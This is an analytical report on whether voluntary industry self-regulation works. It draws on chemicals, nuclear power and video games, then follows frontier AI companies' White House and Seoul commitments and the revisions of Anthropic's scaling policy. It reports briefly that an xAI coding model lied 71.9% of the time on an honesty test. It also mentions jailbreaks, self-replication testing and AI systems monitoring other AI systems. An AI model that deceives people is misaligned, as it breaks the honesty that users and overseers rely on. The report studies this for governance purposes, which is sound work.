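Most shops ignored the age labels for six years, and compliance improved only after the FTC began sending in teenagers to test it. Online platforms generally removed a smaller share of hateful posts when they were less likely to know they were being tested. Loot box labels that had been missing for months or years appeared within weeks of a researcher's complaint. In the last two examples, the firms and their promises stayed the same while the scrutiny changed, so differences between industries can't explain the change in compliance.

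But outsiders could also look up every large chemical plant's toxic releases in a public register, and members of Responsible Care still did no better than other companies. Publishing figures has little effect if nobody acts on them. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the UK government, describes a detailed study of that register. The study found that the public took little interest in the figures and that regulators were the main users, for example when deciding where to enforce the law. Under the EU's hate speech code, platforms' results got worse even though the tests continued.

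INPO is a difficult case for testing by outsiders because it keeps its grades secret from the public. But rival utilities and the insurer see them, and both stand to lose money if a plant is badly run. The marker therefore requires informed outsiders, not necessarily the public. Industries often ask for a similar "safe space" for sharing information privately, but McEntaggart and colleagues know of no well-documented case of this delivering substantial results. They add that Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, doubted that its success depended on secrecy and gave more credit to its organisation and leadership.

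The evidence that continuing pressure makes measures last is better because it includes a comparison within one programme. Under the EPA's audit policy, plants were more likely to keep their promises if inspectors watched them closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat. US privacy programmes weakened after Congress lost interest, and companies in the 33/50 programme lost their lead in pollution prevention once it ended.

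Pressure from businesses can also keep a measure in place. Age labels on video games survived long after the Senate hearings because console makers and shops kept refusing unrated games. No case shows an effect that lasted after all outside pressure had stopped, but such a case would be hard to find because governments usually stop measuring when they stop applying pressure. American shops, for example, may still check teenagers' ages as carefully as they did in 2012.

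### Penalties, auditors and gates

Andrew King, co-author of the first large study of Responsible Care, considers penalties the most important condition for success. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, he writes that successful programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Events at Peach Bottom support his view, since managers there ignored INPO's warnings until the federal regulator closed the plant.

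The shops are a counterexample, because no one could fine a chain for selling Mortal Kombat to a fourteen-year-old, yet such sales to teenagers still fell by more than four-fifths. The FTC's published results and the prospect of a law were enough to make the shops keep their promise, at least when it cost them so little. By contrast, the rating boards could fine publishers heavily over loot box labels, but there is no sign that they did.

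The size of the penalty also matters. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) cites a median EPA fine of $2,300 in 2008, which few large companies would notice. By comparison, returned copies of Grand Theft Auto cost its publisher more than $23 million.

Responsible Care may have reduced chemical accidents in a decade when it expelled nobody. This does not seem to be a second counterexample, because a company that had an accident could expect lawsuits and higher insurance premiums whatever its trade association did. The result suggests that an association can do without its own penalties where others already punish the harm. Companies faced no comparable costs for releasing legal but toxic chemicals.

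The association later tried peer pressure like INPO's. In June 2000, according to Nash, its board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the code and send them the list. The study that found no significant reduction in accidents runs to 2010, so the ranking had no obvious effect on safety. A ranking alone is a much weaker tool than INPO's grades, which come from weeks of inspection and which an insurer and a regulator can act on.

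Mandatory certification by outside auditors produced no measurable benefit in the chemical industry, although many experts treat it as essential. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the others. In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King lists third-party checks among the conditions a programme needs, along with credible penalties, transparency and well-informed outsiders. He has also written that the industry's reforms seemed to be working, citing a 2005 paper in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That paper appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so it isn't evidence of what certification achieved.

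Darnall and Sides's research across several programmes suggests the opposite of the chemical studies. EPOnline reported that companies outside voluntary programmes did 7.7% better than participants on average, but 24% better than participants that monitored themselves, so certified participants must have done better than self-monitored ones. However, careful companies may prefer programmes with auditors. The chemical studies deal with this problem by following the same industry before and after the change.

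Audit quality probably explains part of the disagreement. McEntaggart and colleagues summarise research in which auditors were more lenient when the company they inspected paid them directly, when more auditors were competing for clients, or when they had known the company for a long time. Highly trained auditors got better results. An auditor's independence and skill, and what the auditor examines, are better evidence than a certificate.

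A single gatekeeper is easier to defend as a sign that a measure will last. The console makers' ratings covered their market, while the rival scheme for PC games, which had no gatekeeper, never covered its own. But the gatekeeper has to check for the measure, and Nintendo checked for age ratings much more thoroughly than for loot box labels.

A few firms can agree to raise a standard, but they can abandon it together just as easily. McEntaggart and colleagues report that self-regulation tends to work best in industries with a few similar, closely connected firms, and INPO fits that description. The largest online platforms also have few owners, but all 11 services in the disinformation count withdrew from the same promise to support independent vetting of researchers. One accident could ruin every utility, so utilities had a reason to police each other. Facebook has less reason to police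 TikTok, because it can keep operating if TikTok handles disinformation badly.

### Wording that a firm can break

Germany's testers could show that Twitter had broken its promise because the promise included a deadline and a legal standard. Nobody could have shown that the chemical industry had broken its promise of "ongoing" reductions in waste.

Companies can keep a specific pledge without changing much. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a study by a British conservation charity, describes pledges by large food companies to limit advertising to children. Independent monitors found that the companies complied more than 90% of the time, but children saw only slightly fewer advertisements for unhealthy food. The pledges typically defined children's television as programmes for which children under 12 made up at least 35% to 50% of the audience, so a family show with millions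 of young viewers might not count if enough adults were watching. Many smaller food companies had made no pledge.

INPO is again a partial exception. Its inspectors use their own judgement instead of a checklist, which works only because they are experienced and have full access to the plant. Outsiders without that access need a promise clear enough that they can tell when it has been broken.

### Whether cheap measures last because they ask little

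A sceptic could explain most of the table by cost alone. Shops lost few sales by turning teenagers away, and preventing accidents was probably cheaper for chemical companies than cutting pollution. On this view, companies keep any promise that costs them almost nothing, and the other markers explain little more.

That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because companies would then generally meet easy targets, and RSPB's figures suggest they don't. RSPB scored 161 voluntary schemes from many industries on whether they met their targets, how ambitious those targets were, and how many firms took part. Of the schemes it could score for ambition, 78% rated low. Yet 64% of those it could score for achievement also rated low, meaning they met no more than half of their targets. The two scores had no significant relationship, although RSPB could rate ambition for only about 50 schemes, so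 it may have missed a weak one.

Loot box labels fit the same pattern. Adding one to a game's page cost almost nothing, but most of the games in the Google sample lacked it until a researcher complained. INPO, by contrast, is expensive and has lasted for decades. Its cost is still modest compared with losing a reactor, so the marker is cost relative to the business at stake.

The sceptic is right that a promise is more likely to last if it costs little to keep, whether or not it has any effect. Platforms could keep their promise to review most hate speech reports within a day even as the share reviewed in that time fell by 26 percentage points. The most widespread example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact, which more than 300,000 firms in 171 countries had adopted by 2018, according to Aragón-Correa and colleagues. It requires a management system but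 sets no level of performance. One early study found that certified plants cut emissions slightly more than others, but most later research found that their emissions were similar or worse.

A modest standard can still be the better choice. McEntaggart and colleagues note that small improvements by many firms may do more good than large improvements by a few. If 100 equally polluting firms each cut their pollution by 3%, the industry's total falls by 3%. If only ten firms cut theirs, by 20% each, the total falls by 2%. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off for firms, which find a strict programme more expensive to join but possibly more effective and more respected.

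### Promises that become enforceable

The EU's disinformation code is the only case with a direct count of promises before and after they gained legal weight. The number fell, though US politics may explain part of the drop. The hate speech code went through the same change without a similar retreat. Websites also kept their privacy policies after California made them compulsory, though these policies cost little.

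This marker also differs from the others because it can't cause a company to behave well. It shows which promises the company was willing to have someone enforce, and only after the rules change. If the company drops a promise at that point, there is good reason to doubt that the promise constrained it, but keeping one is weaker evidence that it did, since the promise may require only what the company already does.

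### Evidence from other programmes

Larger reviews support the idea that design matters. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that whether participants' environmental performance improved depended on the rigour of a programme's internal rules. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, a 2021 dissertation, found that differences in design can explain why 20 years of studies disagreed. These results support strict checks and penalties as a group, but don't show that any one of them is necessary. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared the rules of more than 400 programmes, adds that weak monitoring lets firms shirk even where the standard is strong.

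RSPB tested the effect of outside pressure more directly. Among schemes that operated alongside a law or financial incentive, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% avoided a low score on everything RSPB could measure, compared with 8% of the rest. Schemes under a threat did about as well as those alongside a law or incentive. This seems to conflict with the audit policy study, where explicit threats were associated with broken promises. But RSPB compared whole schemes and counted how many firms joined, which a threat may well increase, while the audit study followed individual plants after they had signed.

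The RSPB, which campaigns for environmental law, calls its result indicative only. It grouped schemes that faced no threat of regulation with schemes for which it had no information, and the poorly documented schemes may have scored badly for reasons other than the lack of a threat.

Two British cases from McEntaggart and colleagues allow a small test of the markers on industries that were not used to develop them. In the first, the government pressed companies that lease out pubs to stop taking advantage of their tenants. The companies missed its deadline and made no progress when given a second chance. Their codes had little effective penalty for companies that refused to comply. An explicit threat had again failed to produce the intended conduct, and the government replaced self-regulation with a statutory code in 2016.

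The second case is the Lion mark for British eggs, which began in 1998 after fears about salmonella reduced sales. Producers must vaccinate their hens, keep records that make eggs traceable, and accept regular independent audits. About 85% of British eggs come from the scheme, and McEntaggart and colleagues call it highly successful at reducing salmonella. In 2017 the UK's food safety agency withdrew its advice that vulnerable people should avoid runny eggs, but only for eggs with the mark.

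The Lion scheme has most of the markers, including precise rules, outside checks and customers who can buy something else. The government had publicised its concerns without explicitly threatening a law. The scheme also shows that an input standard can work when the required procedure, here vaccination, is known to reduce the hazard. Vaccination costs more than a prompt on a shop's till, so low cost alone doesn't explain why the scheme lasted.

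### How much the comparison can prove

A marker could match the successes by chance, because the table has only 11 measures, while seven markers, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Several of the measures also share an organisation or the same few companies, so they are not independent. The cases were included partly because someone had collected data on them. If a measure worked but nobody collected data on it, it could not appear as a success, so outside testing may look more necessary than it is.

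Most of the large reviews cover environmental programmes, which may perform unusually well. In RSPB's sample, 53% of environmental schemes scored low on meeting their targets, compared with 88% of other schemes.

The results in the table can't be compared by size, either. A fall in sales to teenagers is a different kind of result from a fall in reactor shutdowns, and some measures had much better comparison groups than others. The measures with the best comparison groups, Responsible Care and 33/50, have among the weakest or most disputed results. The results for INPO and the early hate speech tests look impressive but have no comparison group. Resources (2007), a US environmental policy magazine, concluded from programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan that a cut of about 5% in energy use or carbon emissions was the most such programmes seemed able to achieve. Larger incentives attracted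 more companies but made little difference to how much each one improved. Part of the gap between 5% and the much larger figures for INPO may therefore be progress that would have happened anyway.

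## What frontier AI companies promised governments, and what they did

Frontier AI companies made their first major promises to a government in July 2023 and a second set in May 2024. Neither set named anyone to check compliance, so researchers, journalists and campaign groups did so, mostly by reading what the companies published. They have good evidence on whether companies produced the documents they promised, but much weaker evidence on how the companies build and test their models.

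### Eight promises to the White House

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed them that September, and Apple did in July 2024. The table lists each promise with the 16 companies' average score from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

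| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts test models for dangers | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
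| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The promises took effect immediately and were to last until regulations covered the same issues. In the White House fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Unlike the senators behind the video game bill, it did not offer to drop its plans if the companies acted first, so the companies had more hope of influencing a law than of preventing one. On enforcement, the administration promised only to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

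The wording also gave companies a lot of discretion. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company could launch a model slightly weaker than the best on the market without having to test it or report on it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version specified how much testing was enough.

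A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically keeping most promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting certain flaws, but not for reporting *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the promises. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, a related ability.

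### Scoring the 16 companies

Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement.

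The average company satisfied 52% to 54% of the indicators, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 23%, apparently because it counts Palantir as meeting all three indicators instead of none.

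These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. Companies have the best reason for secrecy about security, because a detailed description of how they guard their weights could help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that they guarded their weights badly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

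The method can also make companies look better than they are, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models. According to Transformer, however, a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe, and the company had rushed its internal tests through in a week.

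The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies satisfied the indicators by default. The average for the 26 indicators for the other promises is about 47%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises were closer to its existing business practices.

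Scores differ even more between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and non-members. The six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six members signed in July 2023, but signing early doesn't seem to explain the gap. Inflection, the only other company that signed that month, scored 37%, no better than most of the late signatories. The leading developers probably had more safety work to report in the first place, which is another case of self-selection.

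The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to advertise that anyway. Only five got credit for publishing safety evaluations, which are less useful for selling a model. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each promise six months after making it, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

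### A deadline set in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of the 16 original signatories had also signed the White House promises. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Four more companies joined later.

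Each company's main promise was to publish a *frontier safety framework* by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards, and when the company would stop development or deployment. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies had to define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that point. They also promised to follow their frameworks and report publicly on how they did so, except where reporting would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

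No government body was responsible for checking whether companies followed their frameworks. Companies only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped assess this, and they could change their approach later as long as they publicly explained why.

Britain did not threaten to legislate if the companies broke their Seoul commitments. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). There was some reason to doubt that the companies would comply. Four leading developers had agreed at a British summit in 2023 to let the government test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide that access. The EU's AI Act was a more definite threat, imposing duties on developers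 of general-purpose models from August 2025.

### Who published a framework

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 published frameworks the month after the deadline, counting a draft from xAI. Its tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also records which signatories had not published one. These lists and company documents show where the 20 signatories stood in late 2025.

| Status | Signatories |
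|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, full version in August | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The Seoul promise can't have prompted the three earliest frameworks, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes as the inspiration for the promise. It probably did prompt many of the others. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and 12 in its next comparison, in March 2025. Companies may also have been preparing for the EU's law, but it did not require anything by February 2025.

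Almost none of the companies that missed the deadline published a framework afterward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later edition of the comparison, still lists only 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese ones. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company whose models are well behind the best could argue that it doesn't develop "frontier AI" as the commitments define it, but it had still promised to publish a framework.

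xAI did eventually finish its framework. The February draft consisted largely of placeholders. The company then missed its own deadline of May 10 for the final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, six months after the summit in France. By the end of the year xAI had replaced it with a framework written to comply with a new California law.

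The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, judged that ten of the original 16 signatories had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled. Meta was among them, even though it had published a framework. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave low marks. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) likewise concluded that adherence was often unclear, and proposed that companies hire outside reviewers. Only Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do so.

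The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published the most recent scorecard. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C-plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D-plus and Z.ai a D-minus, while xAI and Mistral failed. The grades cover much more than the Seoul promises. For example, one indicator is whether a company's staff endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is an opinion, not a safety practice. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but that rating comes from the company's own answer to a survey.

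The same report finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Such a pause was the strictest part of the Seoul promise.

### Missing and late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on March 25, 2025, without publishing a *model card*, a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group.

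Fortune (2025) judged that this broke both sets of promises. Google had agreed in 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models, and it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on common benchmarks. Google later published a model card, and an update mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

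Google can reasonably argue that it complied with the letter of the Seoul text, which requires companies to report on their models but doesn't say when. Its "experimental" label is a weaker defence, since anyone could use the model. A safety report published after release comes too late for outsiders to object before the public is exposed to the risk.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 with no safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI had never signed the White House promises, but the Seoul text also commits companies to report their models' capabilities and limitations.

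In 2026, a dispute arose over whether an update to a Google model needed a new report. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when a model's performance improves materially. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project's Gallagher, recounts that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and then said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. Google may have done the additional evaluations, but outsiders could not check this during the week between the two releases.

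Outsiders could check one of xAI's promises because it set a numerical limit. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### The White House promises after January 2025

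Donald Trump became president on January 20, 2025, and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody cancelled the companies' promises, but the administration that had asked for them was out of office. After Congress lost interest in 2001, several online privacy programmes had dwindled in a similar situation.

The clearest immediate change was that Anthropic removed the White House promises from its website. The Midas Project noticed the removal in March 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the promises. Wang and colleagues later praised Anthropic for a page that matches its actions to its various commitments, and recommended that other companies copy it.

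Some of the promised conduct continued or expanded. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it did not specify which companies had shared information or what kind. OpenAI also kept publishing regular reports on criminals and governments that misuse its models. Both practices help companies protect their own products, so the companies had reasons to continue them without encouragement from the White House.

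Other promises look weaker. Google's omission of a model card came two months after the change of administration. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although it had promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information about risks with governments. But companies were already neglecting some promises while Biden was president. Wang and colleagues' scores are a useful baseline, but their evidence ends three weeks before he left office, so it can't show whether conduct then got worse.

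The period with neither a sponsor nor a law was also short. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, about six months after Trump rescinded the order, and companies knew throughout those months that they were coming. California's law followed in January 2026. The threat of federal regulation has receded. The White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, would not require safety frameworks or independent checks. A company that publishes a safety report today may be keeping its 2023 promise, but it may also be obeying a law passed since then.

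## How AI companies' own safety frameworks have changed

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. After eight revisions, that promise is no longer unconditional, but Anthropic has to publish much more about the risks of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their frameworks, and both have added conditions about what their competitors do.

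### How a framework works

A framework begins with *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company runs *evaluations*, or tests, to see whether a model has reached a threshold. The testers must try hard to draw out the ability, because a model that fails a careless test may succeed for a more skilled user.

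A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company screens users' requests and the model's answers with programs called *classifiers*, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's weights against theft.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

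The last part of a framework is the condition for stopping, which has changed more than any other part of Anthropic's policy.

### Following one threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such a system could speed up progress towards every other dangerous ability. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of progress in AI.

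Suppose in a normal year AI developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently. Together, these gains equal a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The doubling must plausibly come from automation, not just from extra staff or chips, and it must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

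In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of junior researchers. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

In August the company reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and it gave the evaluator METR a private version of the report with more data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that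 the models had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic gave its next assessment in documents for investors, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 2 it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report covered only one model, while the company was telling investors where its research was heading.

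Letting expectations count is reasonable because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late. But outsiders can't judge a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster.

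Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and AI systems that search those logs for threats from employees or from other AI systems. The company also plans to test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and report on its progress. In the November 10 filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

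The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable, so the requirement does not apply yet.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy. The table lists the most important changes and how each affected what the company had promised.

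| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightened |
| 2.0 | Allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Ability to survive and copy itself now prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened |
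| 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Loosened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to hold back models whatever competitors do | Loosened |
| 3.0 | Required regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightened |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined a doubling of progress, and confirmed that the company may pause at any time | Mostly clarified |
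| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out meeting the research threshold if progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Required full risk reports to reach at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | Loosened |
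| 3.4 | Required public risk reports to disclose redactions | Tightened |

Some of the loosening has a convincing technical reason. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic found that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence, so it required rough forecasts instead. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they quickly went out of date.

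The longer gap between tests is harder to assess. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The company said the three-month limit had forced its staff to rush, and extended it to six months. Better tests may well justify a longer wait, but the change also relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just broken.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. The company argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its classifiers than by stealing it, and that only a few employees could steal it.

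The July 2026 change also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. It narrowed the research threshold one week before July 15, and METR later judged that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold as of that date. But Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met just four months later, so it did not benefit from the new wording for long.

### What happened to the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The 2024 and 2025 versions kept the core of this promise, committing Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level.

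Version 3.0 replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops and the others carry on with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

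Chemical companies faced the same free-rider problem, but a company that paid for its own pollution controls still reduced pollution. Anthropic argues that an AI developer that stops alone might make the world more dangerous. This argument depends on Anthropic's models being safer than those that would replace them, which is Anthropic's own judgement.

An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would still oblige Anthropic to act:

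| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it can |
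| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows cover a race with a clear leader and a race in which everyone is careful. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. That situation may also be the most likely, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race, Anthropic would be free to continue, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

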